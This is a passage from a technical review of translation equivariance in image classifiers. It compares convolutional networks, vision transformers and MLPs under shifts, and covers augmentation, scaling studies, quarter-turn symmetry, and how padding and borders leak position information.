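- advanced augmentation, which adds RandAugment, blanks out random rectangles and blends pairs of pictures;
- advanced augmentation without any shifts or shears.

The "random crops" in the basic pipeline are canvas shifts, because the frame is large enough that the picture loses no pixels. The table shows accuracy on centred CIFAR-10 test pictures. The last column gives the largest drop in accuracy at any other position, for networks trained without augmentation.

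| Network | No augmentation | Basic | Advanced without shifts | Advanced | Largest loss under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, batch normalization | 90.85% | 96.10% | 96.35% | 97.74% | 9.0 points |
| ResNet-18, group normalization | 91.48% | 95.96% | 96.06% | 98.03% | 3.5 points |
| ResNet-18, blur | 92.55% | 95.63% | 96.98% | 97.77% | at most about 10% |
| CaiT | 77.58% | 87.69% | 95.09% | 97.25% | up to 30–50% |
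| ResMLP | 79.99% | 87.73% | 91.90% | 96.03% | up to 30–50% |

Without augmentation, the convolutional networks are at least 10 points more accurate than the others on centred pictures and lose much less accuracy when the pictures move. A shift of one or two pixels can sharply reduce the accuracy of CaiT and ResMLP. Advanced augmentation removes most of these differences. CaiT comes within half a point of the ordinary ResNet-18 on centred pictures, and both stay accurate as the pictures move across the frame. The gap also narrows on CIFAR-100, where CaiT rises from 43.43% to 82.46% and the ordinary ResNet-18 from 67.62% to 82.98%. ResMLP also improves greatly but stays behind, at 78.63%, and starts to lose accuracy at large shifts.

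The augmentation pipeline without shifts raised CaiT's accuracy on centred pictures by more than 17 points but did little for its robustness to shifts. Variety in colour, rotation and content did not make up for the lack of shifted pictures in the transformer's training. On CIFAR-10 the convolutional networks did become robust with this pipeline, but Gunasekar warns that the effect did not hold across datasets.

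### From four-pixel to eight-pixel shifts

Basic augmentation shows the network only 81 of the 289 positions, but the ResNet-18 with group normalization was almost equally accurate at all 289, with 95.96% at the best position and 95.63% at the worst. Gunasekar calls this "meta generalization", because training on small shifts also taught the network to handle larger ones. Training with shifts of one pixel was enough to make the convolutional networks almost perfectly robust to shifts of eight pixels.

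Stride probably explains the convolutional networks' results. This ResNet-18 has a total stride of 16, because Gunasekar removed the stride from its first layer. Enlarging the picture turns one original pixel into about 4.7 pixels, so the object returns to the same alignment with the sampling grid about every 3.4 original pixels. Shifts of up to four pixels in both directions cover more than two such cycles. Larger shifts only repeat these alignments in new places, and convolution followed by global average pooling treats all places alike, apart from edge effects. This would also explain why the network trained without augmentation could lose more than five points when the object moved only two pixels. However, one-pixel shifts cover little more than half a cycle, so their success suggests that the network also generalises between alignments.

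CaiT and ResMLP cannot rely on this mechanism, because they treat patches differently depending on where they lie. Results on TinyImageNet, a collection of 64-by-64 pictures in 200 classes, are consistent with this. Gunasekar again trained with shifts of up to four pixels in each direction, or 8 in total when horizontal and vertical movement are added, but tested shifts of up to 16 in each direction, or 32 in total. The ResNets stayed robust over the whole range. With advanced augmentation, CaiT held its accuracy up to a total shift of about 20 pixels and ResMLP up to about 14. All three types of network generalised beyond their training shifts, but the convolutional ones generalised much further than the others. Augmentation and architecture seem to work together here, since a convolutional network learns from a few small shifts what the others have to learn from a wider range.

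### Normalization

Replacing batch normalization with group normalization reduced the loss under shift from 9.0 to 3.5 points without any augmentation. At test time, batch normalization rescales each feature using fixed averages over many training images, while group normalization computes new averages from each test image. Gunasekar suggests that the fixed averages no longer fit when the images are shifted.

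This cannot be the whole explanation. At test time, batch normalization only multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds another, which is perfectly equivariant. Moving a feature map without changing its values would not change its average. The stored averages can become wrong only if stride or the edges of the frame have already altered the features, so group normalization probably compensates for those changes. The second network also standardised its convolution weights, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

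### Limits of the comparison

CIFAR pictures are small, and Gunasekar did not run the comparison on full ImageNet because of the compute required. The largest CIFAR shift is a quarter of the picture's width, so even a picture in the corner of the frame overlaps 56% of the area it covered in the centre. After basic augmentation, the farthest test position is only four pixels beyond the nearest training position in each direction. The main results also include only one model from each family other than the ResNets.

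The area around the photograph is a single blank colour, which makes the task easier than finding an object in a real scene. The photograph's visible outline could help a network locate it, and no other objects come into view when the photograph moves.

Average accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. The ResNet-18 with group normalization and basic augmentation mislabelled 4.04% of the pictures at its best position and 4.37% at its worst. Depending on how far these errors overlap, it could have given the same answer at both positions for anywhere from 91.6% to 99.7% of the pictures.

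## The case that exact equivariance matters little with enough data

With strong augmentation, Gunasekar's vision transformer came within half a point of a convolutional network. Some researchers conclude from results like this that built-in equivariance is a substitute for data, because it gives a network information it could also get from enough training images. If so, equivariance should matter less as the number of images grows, as it does in Elesedy and Zaidi's formula for linear regression.

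A logically independent argument is that exact equivariance can do harm. A network that has to treat all positions alike cannot use position as a clue to what an object is.

### The vision transformer and the role of scale

This view became popular with the paper that introduced the vision transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues pretrained models on ImageNet (1.3 million images), ImageNet-21k (14 million) or Google's internal JFT-300M (303 million), then trained them briefly on the target task. The ImageNet accuracy of a large transformer, ViT-L/16, rose from 76.53% after pretraining on ImageNet to 85.15% with ImageNet-21k and 87.12% with JFT-300M. Convolutional ResNets were better than the transformers after pretraining on ImageNet alone, but the transformers overtook them with the larger collections.

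Tests on random subsets of JFT-300M showed the same pattern. A small transformer did much worse than a ResNet-50 that used similar computation when both trained on 9 million images, but better when they trained on 90 million or more. Dosovitskiy and colleagues concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Their transformers needed two to four times less computation than ResNets to reach the same average accuracy. Adding a convolutional network in front of the transformer helped small models, but the advantage disappeared in large ones.

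They also replaced the absolute position encoding with a relative one. With a simple classifier fitted to five labelled pictures per class, accuracy was 64.2% with the absolute encoding, 64.0% with the relative one and 61.4% with none. The transformer did better with position information, but the type of encoding hardly mattered on ordinary test pictures.

These experiments compare whole architectures. A ResNet differs from a vision transformer in its local kernels and many other details, so the results don't show how much of the difference in performance was due to equivariance.

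### Later comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers

Later work with better convolutional networks removed much of the transformers' lead. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) introduced ConvNeXt, which matched or outperformed Swin transformers of similar size after both were pretrained on ImageNet-22K (the 14-million-picture collection). But Swin has relative position encodings and local windows, so both models in this comparison have strong inductive biases.

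*CoAtNet* (2021) combined convolution with attention and reached 88.56% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 88.55% for the largest of the original vision transformers. That transformer was 2.3 times larger and was pretrained on 23 times as many images. This fits the idea that an inductive bias can replace data, although the two models also differ in other ways.

The largest comparison at similar compute comes from Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They pretrained NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks, on about 4 billion labelled images and compared their best result with published results for transformers. The table gives pretraining compute in core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips.

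| Model | Type | Core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The transformers' hours are estimated from their training speed. The comparison also somewhat favours the NFNets, because their design suits this chip and they used a larger version of the JFT collection. Even so, the result contradicts the common belief that convolutional networks fall behind at scale. It supports the weaker claim that the choice of bias matters little at scale, since two very different architectures reached almost the same accuracy. Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any sensibly designed model.

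Results from other kinds of images are more mixed. *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares two versions of an object detector for aerial and satellite pictures, a convolutional one with 95 million weights and a transformer-based one with 97 million. The convolutional version scored 11 points higher on a standard detection measure in one dataset, but the gap was smaller in a larger dataset. The study matched the models by number of weights, not by compute.

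*nnFoundation* (2026) reports pretraining transformers and convolutional networks on three-dimensional medical scans. Enlarging the transformer substantially improved its results, but enlarging the convolutional network from 102 million to 696 million weights did not consistently help. The project kept both types because the convolutional network was better at local tasks and the transformer was better at global ones.

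Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, tested the extreme case of a multilayer perceptron that takes the whole image as one list of numbers. Trained only on CIFAR-10, with augmentation, it reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for a ResNet-18. A deeper version pretrained on 12 million images reached 94.2%.

Augmentation remained necessary at scale. A smaller version's CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 91.5% to 69.9% when it was pretrained without augmentation. On ImageNet, the deeper perceptron reached only 43.3%, partly because its images were reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Averaging its predictions over augmented copies of each test image raised this to 51.5%. A network that gave the same prediction for every copy would gain nothing from averaging, so this one's predictions still depended partly on the augmentations.

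None of these studies measured accuracy on shifted objects. Standard convolutional networks are not exactly equivariant either, because of their stride. Isolating what exact equivariance contributes at scale requires comparing models that differ mainly in that property, and the best such experiments test symmetries other than translation.

### Equivariance and compute in physical simulations

In *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared a standard transformer with one that has the symmetry of the task built in. Each network received the surfaces of three to ten rigid objects at two moments in a simulation where the objects fall and collide, and predicted where they would be at the next moment. Moving, rotating or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the correct answer in the same way.

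The first experiment held compute fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples. With few examples, the standard transformer had much higher error than the equivariant one. Augmentation with randomly transformed scenes closed the gap, provided training ran for thousands of epochs. This agrees with the view that a network can learn a symmetry from data.

The second experiment provided so much data that the networks never had to reuse an example, and varied the compute C from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The lowest achievable error followed

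L = 1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer, and L = 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one.

The equivariant transformer had about half the standard transformer's error at every compute budget. According to the formulas, the standard transformer's error was 2.3 times as large at the smallest budget and 1.8 times as large at the largest. If this trend continued, the two models' errors would be equal near 10²⁷ operations, but the difference between the exponents is within the statistical uncertainty, so the equivariant transformer's lead may not be shrinking.

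Equivariance kept its advantage even when data were unlimited, which suggests that it does more than replace data. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that an equivariant network can also learn in fewer steps because it searches a smaller set of functions. Some of this advantage may be lost in practice because they counted theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in actual training time, partly because the software for the equivariant model was less efficient.

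Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an even stronger effect when predicting the energies of molecules and the forces on their atoms. They trained on up to 34 million examples, using each one once. Error fell faster with compute in models with more elaborate built-in rotation symmetry, so their lead grew. Penalising an ordinary model for breaking the symmetry did not give the same benefit. All the models received molecules centred on their centre of mass, so the differences between the models concern rotation, not translation.

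### Quarter turns in photographs

Unlike the laws of physics, which have exact symmetries, photographs are usually upright and often centred. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, therefore tested a built-in symmetry on pictures by modifying ConvNeXt so that turning a picture by 90 degrees rotates its feature maps and rearranges the features in a fixed way. Quarter turns move every pixel exactly onto another pixel position, so blended pixel values cannot affect the comparison.

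They trained both versions from scratch on nine datasets with between 3,300 and 262,000 training pictures. The equivariant version was more accurate on all nine, by 10.26 percentage points on average. Accuracy rose from 29.13% to 57.00% on photographs of aircraft models, but only from 83.18% to 85.02% on the largest dataset, which consists of tissue slides. With N training pictures, the best-fitting line for the gain in points was

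gain = 52.74 − 9.72 log₁₀ N.

The formula gives a gain of 13.9 points for 10,000 images, falling to 4.1 for 100,000 and to zero for about 267,000. When both versions were pretrained on ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt was ahead by 2.84 points on average.

The direction of this trend is more certain than its slope. The nine datasets differ in subject as well as size, and leaving out the aircraft pictures reduces the slope from 9.72 to 6.23 points per tenfold increase in data. Repeating the experiment with transformers gave a similar average gain of 10.54 points and a slope of 6.33, but the correlation with dataset size was not statistically significant.

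Model size also complicates the comparison, because the equivariant ConvNeXt has about a sixth as many weights. It may overfit less on small datasets but have too little capacity to benefit fully from ImageNet. Hölzl and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because two equivariant versions with the same number of weights differed by 4.97 points. But that difference only shows that something besides size matters. When they started from a much smaller ConvNeXt, the gain from equivariance was 4.80 points instead of 11.84, as one would expect if the large ordinary network had been overfitting.

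Augmentation with quarter turns lowered the ordinary ConvNeXt's accuracy by 7.71 points on average, although augmentation had worked well in the rigid-body experiment. Rotated scenes in that simulation are as realistic as the originals, whereas most test photographs are upright. The ConvNeXt networks also trained for at most 300 epochs, which may have been too few to learn all four orientations.

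Neither the rigid-body study nor the ConvNeXt study isolates translation in images. The first used no images, and its symmetry combined translations with rotations and reflections. In the second, both networks handle translation the same way and differ only in how they handle rotation. Both studies are evidence about how the value of built-in symmetry changes with data and compute, but specific figures, such as the break-even point of 267,000 images, may not apply to shifted objects.

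### When position is informative

Of the two equivariant versions of ConvNeXt with the same number of weights, one passed the features for all four orientations to the final layer, which could weigh them differently. The other removed orientation before that layer, which made its answers invariant to quarter turns, and this was the version that lost 4.97 points. Orientation helps to identify what a picture shows because photographers usually hold the camera upright, and position can help in the same way.

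Suppose a program has to label blue patches as sky or water. Most sky is smooth and most water is rippled, and sky is usually at the top of the picture and water at the bottom. The training data contain 100 patches:

| Patch | Sky | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, at the top | 36 | 1 |
| Smooth, at the bottom | 4 | 9 |
| Rippled, at the top | 9 | 4 |
| Rippled, at the bottom | 1 | 36 |

A classifier that can use position does best by choosing the more common label in each row, which gets 36 + 9 + 9 + 36 = 90 patches right. A shift-invariant classifier must give all smooth patches the same label, and likewise all rippled patches. It does best by labeling the 50 smooth patches "sky" and the 50 rippled ones "water", which gets 80 right, ten fewer than the classifier that uses position.

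*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves the general rule. An invariant classifier must give the same label to every input in a set that the symmetry turns into one another. Its error is therefore at least the share of inputs whose true label differs from the most common one in their set. In the example, these are 10 smooth patches and 10 rippled ones, or 20%. Neither more data nor a larger network can lower this limit. However, the theorem assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs.

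Now suppose the test pictures come from a tilting camera, so that sky and water are equally likely at the top and the bottom. The position-based classifier labels every patch at the top "sky" and every patch at the bottom "water", regardless of texture, because position was the stronger clue in training. It gets only 50 of 100 patches right, and only 10 if the pictures are upside down. The invariant classifier still gets 80 right in both cases, because the relation between texture and label has not changed.

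More training data from the original source would not help the position-based classifier, since its rule is the best one for that source. It would have to be trained on pictures with sky and water in unusual places. A larger sample may be enough data for high accuracy on similar pictures, but robustness to shifted objects requires data with objects in varied positions.

*Revisiting Spatial Invariance with Low-Rank Local Connectivity* (Elsayed, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2020) measured how much position-dependent processing helps on real images. Its proposed layer learns several kernels and mixes them in proportions that depend on the row and column. With one kernel, the layer is an ordinary convolution plus a bias that varies with position. The researchers put this layer in a small network and trained it without augmentation.

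On CelebA, a collection of portraits aligned so that eyes and mouths are always in about the same place, accuracy at classifying gender rose from 96.66% to 97.73%. An ordinary convolutional network with more features reached only 97.20%, so the extra weights don't explain the whole gain. Accuracy dropped when Elsayed and colleagues placed the faces at random positions in a larger frame.

On CIFAR-10, the mixed kernels raised accuracy from 78.80% to 82.70%, but widening the ordinary network raised it almost as much, to 82.40%. On ImageNet, a wider ResNet-50 did as well as the mixed kernels or better. Strict weight sharing therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly on ordinary photographs. Similarly, Hölzl and colleagues report that global average pooling removed most position information from their networks, yet simple classifiers identified the class better after pooling than before.

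### Convolutional biases that training can override

A network can also start with a convolutional bias and give it up where the data favour something else. d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *ConViT*, built this into a vision transformer by adding a second source of attention. In each head, the weight that patch i gives to patch j is

(1 − g) softmax(qᵢ·kⱼ) + g softmax(−α‖δ − Δ‖²).

The first term is ordinary attention. The second depends only on the offset δ from patch i to patch j, and is largest when δ equals Δ, an offset specific to the head. With α = 2, a patch one step away from offset Δ gets e⁻² ≈ 0.14 times as much weight as the patch at Δ. Nine heads whose Δ values cover the nine offsets in a 3-by-3 square together act much like a convolution with a 3-by-3 kernel. The gate g starts at about 0.73, and training can change g, α and Δ.

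d'Ascoli and colleagues used such layers for the first ten of twelve layers and compared the result, ConViT, with DeiT, a vision transformer with a carefully tuned training procedure. Both trained on different shares of ImageNet, with more epochs for the smaller shares so that the total number of training steps stayed the same.

| Share of ImageNet | DeiT | ConViT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
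| 5% | 34.8% | 47.8% | 13.0 points |
| 10% | 48.0% | 59.6% | 11.6 points |
| 30% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 7.6 points |
| 50% | 74.6% | 78.2% | 3.6 points |
| 100% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 1.5 points |

ConViT's advantage over DeiT shrinks with more data, as the substitution view predicts, but ConViT does not fall behind. ConViT was somewhat larger, with 27 million weights to DeiT's 22 million. The average gate, which sets how much attention depends on offsets rather than content, fell during training in every layer. It came close to zero in layers six to ten, so those layers used almost only content, while some heads in the first five layers kept relying on offsets.

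The convolutional starting point provided only part of the benefit. A larger ConViT trained on 10% of ImageNet reached 59.7% accuracy with the full method and 56.9% with a random start, while a comparable DeiT reached 47.8%. Much of the gain therefore came from the separate attention term for offsets.

ConViT is not translation equivariant, because it keeps the patch grid and the absolute position encoding. d'Ascoli and colleagues found that it relied on the encoding much less than DeiT did, but they did not test it on shifted objects. Its soft convolutional bias does not guarantee robustness to shifts, because training can move the network away from its convolutional initialization and toward the position-based rule for sky and water if that rule fits the training images better.

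## Can convolution alone recognise objects at untrained positions?

If every object appears in the same place during training, only a network's architecture can help it recognise those objects elsewhere. Convolution without stride, followed by global pooling, is enough as long as the objects stay clear of the image's edges. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with plus signs and circles in 16-by-16-pixel images. Its small convolutional network uses global max pooling, which keeps the largest value of each feature over all positions. After learning the shapes near the centre, the network loses no accuracy when they appear in the corners. Standard networks add stride, and many end in fully connected layers, so experiments are needed to find out how much of this ability they keep.

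### Seven networks trained at one position

In the broadest test, by Biscione and Bowers, networks learn 50-pixel items at the left edge of a 224-pixel canvas and then have to recognise the same items everywhere on it. The items come from five collections with ten classes each: handwritten digits (MNIST), Japanese characters (KMNIST), small pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST), renderings of three-dimensional objects such as taps and benches (ShapeNet), and ten pictures of invented objects (Leek10).

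Three of the seven networks were versions of VGG16 with batch normalization: an ordinary one, one with Zhang's blur, and one with the wider padding proposed by Kayhan and van Gemert. In DenseNet-121, layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. The table gives the results for networks trained from scratch and also includes a check that Biscione and Bowers ran on VGG16 with different final layers.

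| Network | Ending | Accuracy across the canvas |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Fully connected | Chance on all five collections |
| VGG16 | Fully connected | Chance on all five collections |
| VGG16, batch normalization | Fully connected | Slightly better than VGG16 |
| The same with blur | Fully connected | Slightly better again, mainly on the two sets of characters |
| The same with wider padding | Fully connected | Slightly better again, mainly on the two sets of characters |
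| ResNet-50 | Global average pooling | Poor, with a checkerboard of good and bad positions |
| DenseNet-121 | Global average pooling | High on most collections |
| VGG16, with or without batch normalization | Global average pooling | 98% |

The layers after the convolutions make the largest difference. Each unit in VGG16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 weights, and training on objects at the left edge gives little information about most of them. Replacing these final layers with global average pooling raised VGG16's accuracy from chance to almost perfect with the same training images. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) proves that the two designs differ in this way for cyclic shifts.

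This also explains why the blur and the wider padding helped so little. Both repair the convolutional layers, but the fully connected layer that follows them in VGG16 still has a separate weight for every position.

Biscione and Bowers say it is unclear why DenseNet-121 succeeded, but suggest that its direct connections to earlier layers may be responsible. A simpler explanation is that DenseNet-121 ends in global average pooling, as Kayhan and van Gemert mention in their survey of network designs. But this pooling is not always enough, since ResNet-50 also ends in it and failed.

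### The same test with people

In *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation*, Blything, Biscione and colleagues (2020) tested VGG16 and people on the same 24 unfamiliar objects. The objects came in pairs with similar parts arranged differently, with one object in category A and the other in category B. VGG16 learned the categories from 40-pixel objects at one position on a 224-pixel canvas. The researchers then moved the objects by up to 160 pixels, four times their width, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

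With global average pooling, accuracy was perfect at every distance. With the usual fully connected layers at the end, a network trained from scratch did not recognise objects far from the trained position. Moving the objects by up to 20 pixels during training helped only within that range. A network pretrained on ImageNet fell only from about 100% accuracy to about 85% at the largest distances.

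Differences in pooling and pretraining help explain why earlier experiments gave conflicting results. Blything and colleagues list five earlier studies that trained convolutional networks at restricted positions. None used global average pooling, and most found a steep loss of accuracy. The clear exception was a study by Yena Han and colleagues, whose network classified Korean letters with 95% accuracy (chance was 50%) after a shift of seven letter widths. It was also the only one of the five networks pretrained on other items, which were digits at many positions.

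Seventy people took part in the human experiments, ten in each of seven versions. They looked at a central cross, and the object disappeared if an eye tracker detected that they had looked away. In one version, they learned the objects at the centre and later saw them for a tenth of a second at different distances to the side. Accuracy was 97% at the centre and 82% at nine degrees of visual angle, or 1.8 object widths. With unlimited viewing time, accuracy fell only from 98% to 94%.

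In two other versions, participants learned objects nine degrees to one side and then saw them nine degrees to the other. Accuracy after this 18-degree shift was 84% in one version and 89% in the other. Seventeen more people did not finish the training within 90 minutes, so these figures cover only those who had learned the objects well.

People are very tolerant of shifts but not completely invariant. The pretrained VGG16 without pooling matched them best, while the version with pooling did better than people. Adults have seen familiar objects all over their visual field, which Blything and colleagues compare to pretraining, so human performance is not evidence that architecture alone can produce this tolerance. Han and colleagues found much less tolerance when people first saw a character to the side than when they first saw it at the centre. Blything and colleagues found no such difference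 and could not explain why the results differed.

### Tolerance learned from other objects

Pretraining on ImageNet helped all seven networks Biscione and Bowers tested, on every dataset. In a later run with 26 classes of handwritten letters, VGG16 reached 5% accuracy across the canvas when trained from scratch (chance was 3.8%) and 84% after ImageNet pretraining. ImageNet photographs look nothing like letters on a black background, so the network must have carried over something fairly general.

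Biscione and Bowers suspected that the ability to recognise objects at untrained positions came from the random crops in ImageNet training, which show objects at different positions. To test this, they replaced ImageNet with their own simple items. They trained four of the networks on one collection placed at random positions across the canvas, fine-tuned them on a second collection placed only at the left edge, and then tested them on the second collection everywhere on the canvas.

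Most combinations gave accuracy far above chance. For example, VGG16 pretrained on letters reached 96.8% on digits it had learned at a single position. Pretraining worked best when the pretraining collection was harder than the one learned afterwards. After pretraining on the ten Leek pictures, the networks did poorly on every other collection.

Fine-tuning could also destroy tolerance that a network already had. Networks trained on ShapeNet objects all over the canvas recognised at least 95% of them, but further training with the objects only at the left edge lowered average accuracy across the canvas to 79.56%. Biscione and Bowers attribute this to catastrophic interference, in which new training overwrites weights set by earlier training. A network whose architecture makes it invariant cannot lose its invariance this way.

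To find out whether the networks had been tolerant before fine-tuning, Biscione and Bowers compared the features in the second-to-last layer. Let T be the average cosine similarity between an item's features at the left edge and its features at another position. Let U be the average similarity between different items at the same two positions. Their score is

I = (T − U) / (1 − U).

If T is 0.95 and U is 0.80, the score is 0.75. Subtracting U corrects for untrained networks that give nearly the same features for every input.

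Networks trained from scratch at random positions scored 0.83 on average on collections they had never seen, compared with less than 0.2 in almost all cases before training. Fine-tuning at one position lowered the score. In an earlier study limited to VGG16, *Learning Translation Invariance in CNNs*, Biscione and Bowers (2020) found that fine-tuning on the harder collections returned the similarity between shifted copies to its level before any training. Pretraining on simple items therefore taught general tolerance to shifts, and poor accuracy after fine-tuning partly reflects the loss of that tolerance.

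### Positions that predict the class

Biscione and Bowers also used VGG16 and handwritten letters to test which kinds of variety in position are enough for a network to recognise objects at untrained positions. In one experiment, they divided the canvas into nine areas and always showed the same two letters in each, so the network saw letters everywhere but each letter in only one area. It recognised letters only in their own areas, and it did not transfer any general tolerance of shifts to digits that it later learned at a single position.

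In another experiment, all 26 letters appeared everywhere except in the upper right quarter during training. The network still recognised some of them in that quarter. Its accuracy there varied between letters and was perfect for E and Z, but Biscione and Bowers could not explain why.

A network trained with the letters T to Z in the upper right quarter of the canvas and the letters A to S in the rest recognised each group only where that group had appeared during training. In the last variant, some letters appeared everywhere and the others only in the upper right quarter. Even when 25 of the 26 letters appeared everywhere, the network never recognised the remaining one outside that quarter.

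Biscione and Bowers conclude that every class has to appear at every position during pretraining. This seems to conflict with their own success in teaching a pretrained network new digits at one position. The difference is probably that all ten digits appeared at the same place during fine-tuning, so position could not help to tell them apart. But if the letter Z appears only in the upper right quarter, an item anywhere else is never a Z. Training rewards the network for learning this rule, which then misleads it when a Z appears elsewhere.

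### How borders reveal position

A network that ends in fully connected layers can easily use position in this way. Kayhan and van Gemert showed that networks consisting only of convolutions and global pooling can do it too, although they should not be able to. The cause is how these networks process the edge of the image. Most networks use zero padding, which surrounds every feature map with zeros so that the kernel can be centred on the outermost pixels and the map keeps its size.

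If a kernel reaches one position to either side and its only nonzero weight is w(1) = 1, the convolution formula reduces to y(t) = x(t − 1), so each output copies the input one position to its left. With zero padding, the input (1, 0, 0, 0) gives (0, 1, 0, 0), but the input (0, 0, 0, 1) gives (0, 0, 0, 0), because the copy of the last pixel would land outside the map. Global max pooling then gives 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, so the network's output depends on the position of the nonzero pixel even though the network applies the same weights everywhere.

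A single layer of this kind can affect only the last pixel, but each further layer moves the pattern one more step towards the edge. In deeper layers with a total stride of 16, one step corresponds to 16 pixels of the original image. A deep network can therefore push a pattern out of the map even if the pattern starts far from the border.

Kayhan and van Gemert tested this by training networks to classify the position of a picture. They first placed an identical patch in the top left or bottom right of an image, and a network with one 5-by-5 kernel and global max pooling learned to distinguish the two positions perfectly. They then shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56 by 56 pixels, put them in the top left or bottom right of a black 112-by-112-pixel square, and added black borders of up to 512 pixels on every side.

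ResNet-18 could distinguish the two positions even with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224-pixel input is more than 112 pixels from an edge, so border effects can reach the entire image. BagNet-33, a variant in which each feature depends on at most 33 by 33 pixels, could not distinguish the positions when the photographs were far from the edge. A classifier trained on the fixed features of networks pretrained on ImageNet could also detect position, and it did so farther from the edge than a classifier trained on random features, so ordinary training on photographs had produced features that carry position information.

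DenseNet-121 passed this test too, although in Biscione and Bowers' experiment it recognised most items across the canvas. The two results are compatible because Kayhan and van Gemert trained the network to tell positions apart, whereas Biscione and Bowers trained it at a single position, where learning to distinguish positions would not have reduced its training error.

### Wider padding

Kayhan and van Gemert's remedy is to pad each side with twice as many zeros, a method they call full convolution. The output then includes every product of a pixel and a weight. In the example above, the outputs become (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) for the spike in the first pixel and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for the spike in the last, so global pooling gives the same value for both.

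One experiment tested the method on a task that does not require absolute position. Each image showed a red and a green block side by side, and the network had to identify which was on the left. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were near the top and pairs with green on the left were near the bottom. One test set kept this arrangement and the other reversed it. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs of a small network with global max pooling.

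| Border handling | Same arrangement | Reversed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With ordinary zero padding or no padding, the networks mostly learned the vertical position instead of the order of the colours. Full convolution prevented this, but it lowered accuracy by ten points when position was a reliable clue. Circular padding, which fills each side with values from the opposite edge, also removed the dependence on position, but the wrapped values lowered accuracy.

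Full convolution also improved results on photographs. Kayhan and van Gemert trained ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and moved the test images diagonally by up to 64 pixels. ResNet-18's consistency rose from 86.43% to 88.38% with full convolution, to 88.32% with Zhang's blur, and to 90.03% with both. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, as expected if borders and stride damage equivariance separately. ResNet-101, the largest network, gained less from using both, rising from 90.76% to 92.86%.

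Full convolution raised a ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% when the model was trained on only 50 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but it made little difference with the whole training set. Training with full convolution also took 15% longer.

Full convolution keeps all the filter outputs, but it does not hide the border completely. Most convolutional layers add a constant, called a bias term, to every output, so even a black area can have nonzero features. The zeros around these features then mark the edge for the next layer. In *Mind the Pad* (2020), Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found this effect in a network with ordinary padding. A black input gave a uniform first feature map, but the second had a visible frame, which grew thicker in deeper layers.

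### Position information inside trained networks

A network's features can encode position even if nobody trains the network to report it. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze the weights of networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained a single small convolution on the networks' features to produce the same left-to-right gradient for every image. This task requires information about where each feature lies.

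The rank correlation with the correct gradient was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but only 0.01 when the small convolution received the raw image. With entirely black images, the correlations for the two networks were 0.75 and 0.99, so the position information did not come from image content. VGG16's deeper layers held more of this information than its early ones. Removing the zero padding from VGG16 lowered its correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. This comparison is imperfect because the weights were trained with padding, and removing it also disturbs the other features.

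In a larger follow-up study, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude that networks cannot encode position without padding. Their result differs from that of the red and green blocks, where the network without padding relied on position most, because they measure position in individual features rather than in the pooled result. Without padding, every feature is the same function of real pixels, so a single feature cannot reveal where it lies. The pooled total can still depend on position, because the kernel covers the outermost pixels fewer times than the others, and a pattern near the edge can therefore contribute less, or nothing.

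Position information in the features can survive global pooling. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) shows that it can be encoded in which features respond, for example if one feature is active only near the top of the image and another only near the bottom. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that detecting the padded edge takes up 1% to 3% of a model's complexity.

Borders can also make a network miss objects. Alsallakh and colleagues examined a traffic light detector that detected a light in one video frame but missed it in the next, after a small vertical movement. Border effects had raised the background score in a horizontal band near the top of the image. The detector gave a clearly visible light inside this band a score of only 7%, but detected it easily when the researchers shifted the scene up or down. Retraining with mirrored pixels instead of zeros at the border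 raised average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from 49.58% to 57%.

Part of the problem is that padding can be uneven. In a ResNet, a feature map 112 positions wide becomes 114 wide with a zero on each side. A three-position kernel with a stride of 2 is applied 56 times and covers only the first 113 positions, so it never reaches the zero on the right. With the standard 224-pixel input, this happens at all five downsampling layers, always on the right and at the bottom. Enlarging the input to 225 pixels makes the padding even and raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%. VGG networks avoid the problem because their pooling layers use no padding.

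### Failures without a clear cause

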